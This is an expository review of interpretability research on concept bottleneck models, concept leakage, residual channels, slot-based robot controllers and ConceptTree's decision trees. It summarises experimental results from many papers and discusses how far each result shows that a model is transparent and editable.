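In the cup example, rounding the values would stop the network from hiding class information in them. Both 0.6 and 0.9 would become "yes", and the model would be right half the time from the start, which would show that the concept "cup" can't separate the classes. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem when there are many concepts, because a jointly trained network can switch an irrelevant concept on or off to signal a particular class.

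### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the simplest measure, surplus accuracy, which is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the cup example, the model scores 100% but the true concept allows at most 50%, so the surplus is 50 percentage points.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed measures that look at each concept separately. They use mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. For a predicted concept ĉ, its true value c and the answer y, the 2026 studies write concept-task leakage as

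CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the cup example, the predicted value reveals the class completely (1 bit), the true value reveals nothing (0 bits) and H(y) is 1 bit, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

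*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) adds CTL to the training objective as a penalty. Its models classify news articles from text and a picture, using concepts such as "athletic performance". Early in training, the values for this concept differed between technology, music and food articles, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. As the penalty took effect and concept errors fell, the three distributions became almost identical. On this dataset, N24News, the finished model had a CTL of 0.005, compared with 0.377 and 0.388 for two rival designs. Its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.5% for a network without a bottleneck. It was also the only model that kept gaining accuracy as the researchers corrected more concepts. One rival became less accurate with corrections, as the cup model does.

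However, another AI model produced the "true" concept values in this experiment, and CTL counts only information beyond those values. It therefore does not count any hints about the class that the values already contain.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalized a broader quantity, the total information that the concept values carry about the image, while rewarding information about the answer. They measured leakage with an impurity score that rises when a concept's value reveals more about other concepts than it should. On CUB, the penalty lowered the score of a soft, jointly trained model from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. The intervention curve for this kind of model dipped in the middle without the penalty but rose steadily with it. Hard values alone lowered the impurity score of a jointly trained model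 only to 4.31.

Galliamov and colleagues then removed the most useful half of the concepts. The soft model's impurity score rose sharply, to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. When the concepts no longer cover what the task requires, training encodes the missing information in the remaining ones, and a penalty only partly prevents this.

### Is leakage always a fault?

These models are attractive because their decisions are supposed to depend only on named concepts, and the usual view is that leakage undermines this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) take this view in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They draw on a standard that requires a good representation of a concept to contain all the information about that concept and nothing else. Ordinary training enforces only the first requirement, so a model can predict every concept well without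 having a real bottleneck. They are also wary of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, because a vector has more room for unrelated information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this standard is impractical. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal attributes, a strict model will struggle to recognize reptiles. An accurate model must then get the missing information from the image by another route, and in this view researchers should focus on keeping that route from interfering with the named concepts.

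Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to contain all the information in the image about the answer that the listed concepts don't provide. Localization requires the model's information about a listed concept to be in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to the training objective. This loss is the model's error on the answer when all the listed concepts are set to their true values, so the predictor has to learn to use correct concepts together with the extra information.

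The main experiment used CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict, independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed values and the intervention loss reached 73.3%. Both predicted the named concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model benefited more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily when predicting each species. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of these inputs, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the intervention loss, the average was 2.01.

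This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin editability. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence about transparency, because it ignores the other 517 inputs. Many small weights can add up, and the unnamed values evidently matter a lot if they help raise accuracy by 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain the task either. The second point is true, but a reader can still reconstruct the decision of a strict model with hard values from its list, even when the decision is wrong. An investigator might prefer such a model to a more accurate one whose log omits half of what influenced its decision.

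### Residual channels

The 500 unnamed values are a residual channel, a second path from the image to the predictor that carries information the concept list leaves out. The predictor computes y = f(c, r), where c is the named concepts and r is the residual. A robot controller that receives both the named concepts and the camera image has the same structure. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that when a person corrects "bone spur", c changes, but r may contain its own evidence about bone spurs, which the correction doesn't affect.

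Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by having the model learn how concepts and residual values vary together. When someone corrects a concept, the model also shifts the residual values that usually change with it. On the 22-concept version of CUB, the model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to above 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. A simple classifier that received only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual was supplying useful information beyond the concepts.

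They also varied the size of the residual. With 20 residual values, the model responded to corrections even without the intervention loss. With 500 values and no intervention loss, correcting the concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy, because the predictor had learned to rely on the residual. Adding the loss restored the response. All of these versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so checking only whether the displayed concepts were correct would not have shown how much a model relied on them.

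### Corrections that make the answer worse

Accuracy after every concept has been corrected is also a poor guide to ordinary use, since people will correct two or three of the 112 attributes for each picture and leave the rest unchecked.

Partial corrections can make a correct output wrong, even in a model without leakage. Suppose a robot marks a tray as ready if it holds exactly one cup, and its concepts are "cup on the left" and "cup on the right". The cup is on the left, but the robot detects it only on the right. It still correctly marks the tray as ready because the two mistakes cancel out. If a person corrects only "cup on the left", the robot counts two cups and wrongly marks the tray as not ready. The output is right again once the person also corrects "cup on the right".

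*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this happens in models with residual channels. The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, corrects part of the earlier argument. It proves that even when a model satisfies localization exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency, correcting a concept can raise the expected error by any amount. The two conditions restrict what information the representation contains, but not how the predictor responds to combinations of corrected concepts and unchanged residual values that were absent from the training data.

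Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312, trained models on each set and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error slightly, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. The researchers then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and shrank the worst increase by 92.6%. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

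These figures count any increase in average error, however small, and most of the increases were small. On the usual measure of loss, the worst point was on average 0.0054 above the starting level. Correcting every concept lowered the loss by only 0.0019, so the average worst increase was larger than the final gain. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required. A person who corrects one entry in a robot's scene description can't assume that the robot will act better.

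### The gap to ordinary networks

The table compares accuracy in percent. The strict models have hard concept values or independent training. The last column gives the best concept-based model in each comparison, which usually has leakage, richer concept values or a residual channel.

| Dataset | Source | Ordinary network | Strict model | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | Koh and colleagues | 82.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
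| CUB, 200 bird species | Galliamov and colleagues | 91.9 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | Marcou and colleagues | 68.6 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| CUB, 15 bird species | Moreau and colleagues | 91.3 | 66.2 | 79.3 |
| CUB with 22 concepts | Marcou and colleagues | 64.8 | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| AwA2, 50 kinds of animal | Galliamov and colleagues | 89.3 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| AwA2 with 9 concepts | Marcou and colleagues | 92.5 | 68.2 | 91.9 |
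| aPY, everyday objects and animals | Galliamov and colleagues | 86.6 | 79.2 | 87.9 |

In the CUB rows, Marcou and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from a bottleneck, while Galliamov and colleagues found a loss of 14 points for the best concept model and 27 for a strict one. The best concept models in the two studies are only six points apart, but the ordinary networks differ by 23, so most of the disagreement comes from how strong an ordinary network each team chose as its baseline. Against a strong baseline, concept models are still well behind on fine distinctions between birds. The larger of the two networks that Moreau and colleagues tested narrows the gap only to about 10 points (85.3% against 95.8%), even though their models also received text descriptions written from each bird's annotated attributes.

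The accuracy gap mostly disappears on coarser tasks. The best concept models come within one percentage point of the ordinary network on AwA2 and slightly exceed it on aPY. On AG News, a text dataset, the low-leakage model of Moreau and colleagues matches the ordinary network at 90.6%.

The results with incomplete concept lists show how much error comes from missing concepts and how much from predicting concepts incorrectly. With 22 concepts on CUB, a simple classifier given the true concept values is 84.9% accurate, so missing concepts account for about 15 points of error. The strict model loses another 37 points through mistakes in predicting the concepts from pixels. With 9 concepts on AwA2, missing concepts account for 24 points and prediction errors for 8. A better concept detector would therefore help most on CUB, and a longer concept list would help most on AwA2.

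A residual channel recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but only by letting information outside the named concepts influence the decision. The measured trade-off is therefore mainly between covering what the task requires and explaining the decision completely. These goals hardly conflict when the concept list covers the task and the detectors are good.

### Who supplies the concept labels

Radiologists labelled the x-ray concepts, and volunteers or paid annotators can label birds, but most tasks have no concept labels, so engineers increasingly get them from AI models. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, identifies which ones appear in each training picture. In Moreau and colleagues' news experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, scored how well each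 concept matched the picture, and a separate text model scored how well it matched the article. Other methods use Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches a given phrase.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-made concept labels with expert annotations on three datasets. Every method used the experts' vocabulary, so only the labelling varied. The machine-made labels could differ considerably from the experts', and models often gave correct answers using poor concepts, so task accuracy was not a reliable sign of concept quality.

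A post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes an ordinary trained network, freezes it, and adds a layer that converts its internal activations into concept values and a predictor that works from those values. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer with random weights, so that each "concept" was a meaningless mixture of activations. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 kinds of everyday object, these models were about as accurate as models with the same number of named concepts.

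This happens because a predictor that receives enough random mixtures can recover the original activations, just as anyone who knows the values of 2u + 3v and 5u − v can solve for u and v. The predictor can then classify the picture as the ordinary network would have, regardless of the names attached to the mixtures.

Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluated the concepts themselves on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts are known. They compared the trained predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts. The fixed predictor can succeed only if the concept values represent the concepts they are named after. The table gives their results in percent.

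| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained predictor | Fixed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, different-looking pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 (another vision model) | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained predictor is almost perfect in every row, so it compensates for errors in the concepts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed predictor does little better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though 85% of the concept values are correct. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that learns to predict "absent" too often can still have high concept accuracy.

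Flipping a quarter of the labels at random had almost no effect, because random errors average out over many pictures, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept layer learns to detect water, and more pictures labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake.

Elements is a hard test for these labellers because plain shapes on a white background look nothing like the photographs they learned from, and the figures for household objects might be much better. But the third row shows that bad labels are not the only problem. The labels there were true, and the concept layer got 98% of concepts right on pictures like those it had learned from, yet it failed on the task because the pictures looked different.

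Engineers can test for this kind of mismatch without labelling concepts in the new setting. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish training pictures from new ones using the network's activations. The more easily it could tell them apart, the more concept errors the model made on the new pictures, with a correlation above 0.9 across their datasets. A robot team could run the same check on its training photographs and a day's footage from the robot's camera before trusting the model's concept predictions, such as "cup".

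## Experiments with object slots in robot manipulation

An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts one value per concept for the whole picture. If "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate" all have high values, those values don't show whether the red object is the cup or the plate, so a robot arm can't use them to pick out the red cup. Slots avoid this confusion by giving each object its own unnamed vector. A network can learn to produce slots without the annotations that a concept bottleneck model needs. Robotics researchers have mostly tested whether slots help a robot succeed at its task, rather than whether people can tell what the robot has perceived.

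### How slot attention works

The usual way to produce slots is slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, use a version for a simulated robot arm that works as follows:

1. A pretrained vision network cuts a camera image into 196 patches and computes a feature vector x_i for each patch.
2. The program sets up seven slots, each a vector s_j of 256 numbers. In many versions the starting values are random, so the numbering of the slots means nothing.
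3. For every patch and every slot, the network computes a match score, M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D. Here k and q are learned transformations, and D is the length of the vectors they produce.
4. The slots compete for each patch. The weight of slot j on patch i is W_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), so the weights on any one patch add up to 1.
5. Each slot gathers the features of all the patches in proportion to its weights, and a small network uses the result to update the slot.
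6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat a few times.

Suppose a patch shows part of a cup, and three slots have match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for it, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first slot takes in most of the patch's features, which makes it more similar to the patch. If its score rises to 4 in the next round and the others stay the same, its weight becomes 0.94. Neighbouring patches of the cup have similar features, so the same slot tends to get the largest weight for them too.

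During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the image, or its patch features, from the slots alone. This encourages each slot to describe one coherent region, even though the training uses no object labels.

The final weights give each slot a mask, which shows the image patches assigned to it. People can read the masks by colouring each slot's patches on the image. In one of Li and colleagues' pictures, a single slot covers 122 of the 196 patches, mostly the table, while smaller slots cover the cube, the goal marker and the arm. People can't read the 256 numbers inside a slot this way. For the cup near the table's edge, a mask would show that the robot had separated the cup from the table, but not whether the slot recorded that the object was a cup, that it was full or that it was close to falling.

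A slot can also contain information from outside its mask, because vision transformers, the kind of network used here, mix information between patches before the slots start competing. For example, a slot whose mask covers only the cup may contain information about the table around it.

### Picking up a cube with different encoders

Li and colleagues asked whether object structure itself helps a robot or whether slots simply give the controller more input. In their simulation, a robot arm had to grasp a red cube and move it to a target position. They trained the controller on 1,000 demonstrations and tested it on new cube and target positions. They kept the controller, goal information and image resolution the same and changed only the encoder, which turns images into vectors. All the encoders built on DINO, a vision network trained without labels.

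| Encoder | Vectors per time step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One global vector per camera | 2 | 32.6 |
| Coarse grid of patches | 32 | 31.7 |
| Slots | 14 | 55.0 |
| Full grid of patches | 392 | 1.0 |

Using sixteen times as many vectors without object structure did not improve on the global encoder. The last row is not a fair comparison, because the full grid used so much memory that the controller could process only one frame at a time and plan only one step ahead.

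The 22-point advantage is large compared with the roughly three-point variation between repeated runs. But the slot encoder had extra training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so structure was not quite the only difference. The result also comes from a single task with one cube.

### New clutter, textures and lighting

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested how well slot-based robot controllers work when the scene looks different from the demonstrations. They trained controllers on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on four tasks with a real Franka arm, such as putting cans into a bin. They then tested them with unfamiliar objects (distractors), changed textures or, in simulation only, changed lighting. The table gives success rates in percent. DINOv2 and Theia each supply a grid of 196 patch vectors. The slot encoders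 add slot attention to DINOv2 and supply ten slots.

| Encoder | Simulation: distractors | Simulation: textures | Simulation: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots trained on photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots trained on robot videos | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

Slots clearly helped with new textures and lighting, but distractors were harder. In simulation, slots trained on photographs did worse than the plain patches they were computed from, and Theia did best. On the real arm, slots did better in both conditions, although each figure is based on only 48 attempts. Even the best encoder failed more than half the time when the scene changed.

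*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, contains the same simulation results for these slot encoders, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They differ on DINOv2, which averaged 18% success under changed conditions in the earlier paper and 39% in the later one. Slots trained on photographs averaged 46% in both papers, so their advantage over DINOv2 shrank from 28 points to 7. As with concept bottleneck models, the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline.

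The 2025 study separately tested a low-cost real-world arm on five household tasks. The best encoder, which carried its slots from one video frame to the next, succeeded in 72% of attempts in familiar conditions, 58% with new lighting, 50% with new textures and 24% with distractors. ResNet-50, a standard image network, succeeded in 50%, 32%, 22% and 8%, respectively. Theia again did best with distractors, at 32%.

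*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compares slots with R3M, a network pretrained on first-person videos of people. In familiar conditions, a simulated arm pushed a cube to a target in 69% of attempts with slots and 88% with R3M. When the distractors had unfamiliar colours, success fell to 55% with slots and 26% with R3M. On a harder task, picking up the cube and moving it to a set position, the arm succeeded in 56% of attempts with slots and never with R3M. However, only the slot encoder had been trained on images of these tasks.

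Slots seem to help most when a task depends on relations between objects. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) trained simulated arms by trial and error, using a network that predicts how each slot will change after an action. When the target was always red, their system succeeded in 89% of attempts on average, against 84% and 82% for two leading methods without slots. When the target was the object whose colour differed from all the others, it succeeded in 75%, against 17% and 33%. A version of their system with an ordinary image encoder succeeded in 7%. Finding the odd one out requires comparing the objects, which is easier when each has its own vector.

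### Errors that remain with slots

Li and colleagues also sorted failed attempts by type, using a script that tracks the arm's movements and whether it has grasped the cube. A "no-grasp" failure means the arm never held the cube. In a "near miss", the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the target but the final placement failed. They sorted failures only for controllers with slots, varying how they specified the target, so the results show which errors remain when a robot has slots but can't show which errors slots prevent compared with other encoders.

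Near misses made up 31% when the controller had no target information beyond the camera images. Giving it the target's pixel coordinates reduced them to 21%, and giving it the exact 3D position reduced them to 2.5%. No-grasp failures didn't improve, with 15, 15 and 24 in 200 attempts, in that order. Overall success was only 31% without the coordinates, even though a slot often covered the goal marker. A clean mask over an object evidently doesn't guarantee that the controller gets a precise enough position from the slot.

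On a second task, stacking the red cube on a green one, the same design succeeded in only 5.3% of attempts, and in 144 of 200 the arm never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm blocking the camera's view as it approached. Their encoder starts afresh on every frame, so it can't keep track of a cube it no longer detects, which is the problem anchoring was meant to solve. The script uses no images, so it shows when the attempts failed but not that occlusion was the cause.

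Other failures come from the way slots divide the scene. Chapin and colleagues looked at the masks in cluttered scenes and found that the slots for the gripper or the target object also contained features of distractors, a problem they call slot merging. Because slot attention can run with any number of slots, they used an encoder trained with ten slots and trained new controllers with four to twenty.

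| Number of slots | Success in familiar scenes (%) | Success with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not stated | 34 |
| 10 | 76 | 46 |
| 20 | about 61 | 60 |

With too few slots, several objects have to share one. With twenty, distractors get slots of their own, but in a simple scene the extra slots may split one object into parts, which gives the controller more vectors to process. Nobody can choose the right number of slots in advance for a kitchen where the number of objects keeps changing.

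A system can work well even when it splits one object across several slots. SOLD did well with the robot itself split across three slots, with separate slots for parts such as the gripper's jaws. But splitting means that a slot doesn't reliably correspond to one thing people have a name for, so counting the slots would give the wrong number of detected objects.

### Success rates and transparency

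The five studies that gave a robot controller slots (Li and colleagues, the three by Chapin and colleagues, and SOLD) measured success rates, and their evidence on transparency consists of pictures. Mosbach and colleagues describe SOLD as interpretable because maps of the controller's attention highlight the robot, the cube and the goal but not distractors. In one sequence, the controller attended to the goal marker as it had appeared 15 time steps earlier, before something hid it. These maps are suggestive, but they show where a network draws information from, not what it does with it. To test whether the controller used the highlighted slots as the maps suggest, the researchers would have had to change those slots and check whether the arm moved differently.

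A direct test of editability would transfer the cube's slot from one scene into another where the cube lies elsewhere, then check where the arm reaches. None of the five studies reports this test. Higher success rates can't substitute for it, because a controller can benefit from separated vectors that no person can interpret.

The masks, a readable part of the representation, did help researchers find faults. After noticing merged slots, Chapin and colleagues correctly predicted that extra slots would help with distractors, and success rose from 46% to 60%.

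Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) give a weaker explanation. Their robot arm carried a cube to a position directly above a bin but never let go. When they decoded the slots back into an image, the cube appeared to be in the bin, so they suggested that the robot had misjudged the cube's position from the single camera view. This is plausible, but they didn't correct the slot to see whether the arm would then release the cube.

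### Giving slots names and editable values

In *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024) investigated what a slot's numbers mean by changing them one at a time and decoding the result into an image. They used a simulated agent that pushes coloured shapes around. Its slots have 16 numbers each and come from a different method, which repeatedly refines a guess about each object. Two of the numbers controlled position, three controlled colour and one controlled size. Shape and orientation were mixed together across several numbers, and others had no visible effect. The position numbers used axes at an arbitrary angle to the image, so neither could simply be labelled "left–right".

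The agent learned conditional rules from example episodes, such as moving squares and ellipses to the right if the scene contains a heart and to the left otherwise. To apply a rule, it computes a desired state for each slot, and the decoder can turn these states into a picture that shows where the agent is trying to put each shape. Training used three objects, but the agent also handled scenes with two to five. Two standard learning methods failed to learn a rule of this kind from pixels, although both succeeded when given the objects' true positions. The researchers call the slots "proto-symbols" because they take the place of symbols in the rules, but the words "heart" and "square" appear only in the researchers' own descriptions.

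*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) turns slots into codes that people can name. Its comparison of methods rates plain slot attention as only partly inspectable and not revisable. The system divides each slot into blocks, which tend to specialize in properties such as colour or size, and groups similar block values into clusters, each with a code such as A3. A person can look at example objects for A3, decide that it means "purple", and then merge it with another purple cluster, delete it or add examples.

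The codes retain most of the information about the objects. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, a classifier trained on 2,000 examples identified properties with 97.3% accuracy from the codes and 98.9% from the original vectors. With only 20 examples, accuracy was higher from the codes (88.6%) than from the original vectors (79.1%).

In a harder test, pictures of objects replaced the digits in sudoku puzzles. With ten example pictures for each digit, a solver completed about 50% of the puzzles using the codes, compared with about 61% using slots trained on property labels and 100% using the true properties. One misread picture can make the solver fail. If a puzzle had 30 pictures and the system had a 98% chance of reading each one correctly, it would get all 30 right only about 55% of the time. A robot that plans over many objects would face the same problem.

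Corrections based on simulated human feedback increased the number of puzzles solved, especially when there were few examples. Corrections by GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, helped when there were few examples but hurt when there were more, because GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions led the system to merge or delete too many codes.

Some codes mixed meanings, such as "red or grey" and "blue, green or purple", which matters when people use them to interpret decisions. The researchers trained a classifier on the codes and translated its explanation for each of three classes into words. "Large grey cube" became "a large gray object", "small metal cube" became "a small cube", and "large blue sphere" became "a blue sphere". Each translation lacks one property, and a reader can't tell whether the classifier didn't use that property or the explanation left it out.

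*Neural Concept Binder* also includes a test of editing. In some training images, the colour grey was a misleading clue to the class. Setting the grey codes to zero made the classifier more accurate on images without that clue, and worked better than retraining it to avoid grey in its explanations. Here, changing a named value had the effect its name suggested. However, the test used only synthetic images and no robot.

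*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) works with photographs and uses named concepts from the start. It cuts out each object with a pretrained detector instead of using slots. A second model, built on CLIP, assigns words to each cut-out and to the whole image, and a weighted sum of the results gives the answer. The main test was COCOLogic, in which ten classes depend on combinations of objects, such as "pair of pets". Accuracy was 68.8%, against 58.8% for a whole-image bottleneck and 60.0% for a whole-image bottleneck allowed as many active concepts as the object-centric model. With a general-purpose detector, accuracy fell to 62.4%. The better detector had been trained on the COCO object types that define the classes, so part of the gain came from existing human labels.

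The system can lose track of which concepts belong to which object when it combines the cut-outs. If it keeps only the highest value for each concept, or adds up or counts the values, a red cup beside a blue plate again looks the same as a blue cup beside a red plate. Keeping a separate list for each object avoids this, but the input grows with every object, and accuracy was generally lower than with sums or maximums. The paper illustrates interpretability with examples, such as a description that shows two pelicans where the whole-image version gave only "pelican", but doesn't test what happens when people correct the concepts.

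For a robot, it may be enough to label each object's role. *DOCIR* (Emukpere, Deffayet and colleagues, 2025) splits the camera image into three masked images, one each for the robot, the object to pick up and the obstacles. The paper compares this with a controller that receives a separate masked image for each object plus a code identifying the target. With nine objects on the table and a new target in each episode, the controller using roles had a 94% success rate at picking, compared with 3% for the controller using separate object masks. When the target was always the same, the success rates were 91% and 87%. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the controller which object mattered in a form it could easily use.

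In simulation, the simulator supplied perfect masks. On a real arm with five objects, the masks came from a segmentation model fine-tuned on about 1,800 images of the scene, and the robot still succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts. The changing-target experiment was in effect also a test of editability, since assigning the role of target to a different object made the arm pick up that object. But the roles are instructions about what to do, and the controller has no named entry for facts such as a cube lying near the table's edge.

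## Robots that choose actions from named concepts

Some robots store facts, such as whether the microwave door is open, in entries that a person can check, and choose their actions from those facts. None of the slot-based controllers had such entries. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a real robot arm that puts groceries away, heats bread, pours cola and brews coffee. The arm already has a library of trained skills, such as open(microwave) and move(bread, plate), and ConceptTree only selects which skill comes next.

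### From camera image to skill

Wen and colleagues build the system in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the task description, the list of skills and the correct order of skills. It proposes yes-or-no concepts that a camera image can show, such as bread_inside_microwave. The researchers then remove vague and duplicate concepts, which leaves 11 for heating bread and 21 for making coffee.
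2. A vision-language model, GPT-5.1, labels each concept in the training images as 1 (true) or 0 (false). Its prompt tells it to answer 0 when uncertain.
3. A fixed, pretrained image network turns each image into 512 numbers. For each concept k, a projection layer computes a weighted sum z_k of these numbers and converts it into a value between 0 and 1, c_k = σ(p_k z_k + q_k). Here σ is an S-shaped function, and training adjusts the weights, p_k and q_k so that the values match GPT-5.1's labels.
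4. A decision tree compares one concept value at a time with a learned threshold and branches left or right until it reaches a skill. It can also use the concept values from the previous decision, which Wen and colleagues call history.

The robot needs neither GPT model after training. A decision takes 3.2 to 5.8 comparisons on average, depending on the task, so a person can follow it by hand. The whole tree for the coffee task is much larger, with about 55 comparisons.

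The training set is small. Wen and colleagues recorded five demonstrations per task and kept 50 images from the start of each skill. GPT-5.1 labelled only the first image in each group of 50, and the other 49 received the same labels. The labels for the 21 coffee concepts therefore come from 55 images.

### What the completion rates measure

Completion rate is the share of a task's decisions that the system gets right before its first mistake. Heating bread takes seven skills, so a system that first goes wrong on the fifth scores 4/7, or 57%. After a wrong choice, the researchers recorded the error and had the arm carry out the correct skill instead. The rate therefore measures how well the system chooses skills, not how often the robot would have finished the task by itself.

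The table gives completion rates in percent for the versions with history. The first comparison method is a vision-language model that picks skills directly. The next two are concept bottleneck models that get their concept labels in other ways. The linear version uses ConceptTree's concept values but replaces the tree with weighted sums.

| Task | Decisions | Vision-language model | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Linear version | ConceptTree |
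|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snacks | 9 | 43.1 | 34.4 | 56.4 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| Heating bread | 7 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Cola | 9 | 19.6 | 35.8 | 24.7 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
| Coffee | 11 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 17.1 | 18.2 | 37.1 |

On the cola task, ConceptTree made about 8.6 correct decisions before its first mistake, compared with 1.8 for the vision-language model. On the coffee task, it got through about four of eleven decisions before its first mistake, while the vision-language model usually got the first one wrong. The coffee result is the least certain, because each system had only five test episodes and ConceptTree's rate had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs.

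History helped most with heating bread, where it raised ConceptTree's rate from 35.7% to 84.6%. After closing the microwave, the arm has to set the switch and then open the microwave again. The door is closed and the bread is inside before both of these actions, so the arm can't choose between them from the current image alone. It can choose using the previous values, because the door was open one decision before the arm had to set the switch.

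The comparison with the vision-language model does not fairly test readable designs against unreadable ones. Wen and colleagues gave all the systems the same images and choice of skills, but they describe the vision-language policy as "directly querying" a model with the task description, which suggests that it did not learn from the demonstrations. The metric may also penalize it for harmless choices. The expert sequence puts the mango in the fridge before the lemon, so starting with the lemon counts as an error. A model that has not learned from demonstrations can reliably follow this order only if the task description includes it.

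The concept models are better matched because they share the same concept lists. Compared with the linear version, which is the closest match, the tree does better on three tasks but scores five points lower on the easiest. The study doesn't include an ordinary network trained to map the same images directly to skills, so it doesn't show whether using concepts reduces accuracy.

Each task also has one fixed sequence of skills, so a script that output this sequence without using the camera would score 100% on all four tasks. The rates therefore measure how well the concept values indicate the current stage of a familiar routine, but not what the robot would do if, for example, someone had already put the bread in the microwave.

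### Correcting "bread inside microwave"

Wen and colleagues illustrate editing with a mistake from the bread task. The bread was in the microwave and the next skill should have been close(microwave), but the system chose open(microwave). The value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the branch for bread that is not inside. When a person set the value to 1 and changed nothing else, the tree chose close(microwave).

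This edit had the effect the concept's name suggests, without retraining. Trees suit such edits better than the weighted sums in most concept bottleneck models, because a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls. A person who enters 1 where the model would have produced 0.8 therefore usually does no harm.

The narrow margin is more worrying. A reader would take 0.555 to mean that the bread is probably inside, which it was, but the tree counted it as not inside because the value was below the threshold of 0.578. The training algorithm chose that threshold because it best separated the skills in the demonstrations, and it need not be the point at which "bread inside microwave" becomes true. In another of the paper's examples, the threshold for "cabinet door open" is 0.29, so the tree would count a door with a value of 0.35 as open when a reader would think it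 was closed.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a useful control for experiments of this kind. The researchers supply the model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, instead of the true concept value. In the microwave example, 0.555 rounds to 1, so the control would have made the same edit as the person. The person's correction only removed a mismatch between the value and the threshold, and added no information about the bread. The cabinet example is more convincing because the value was 0.20 although the door was open. The person therefore corrected an error, and the arm's next skill changed from opening the cabinet to putting a box of crackers inside.

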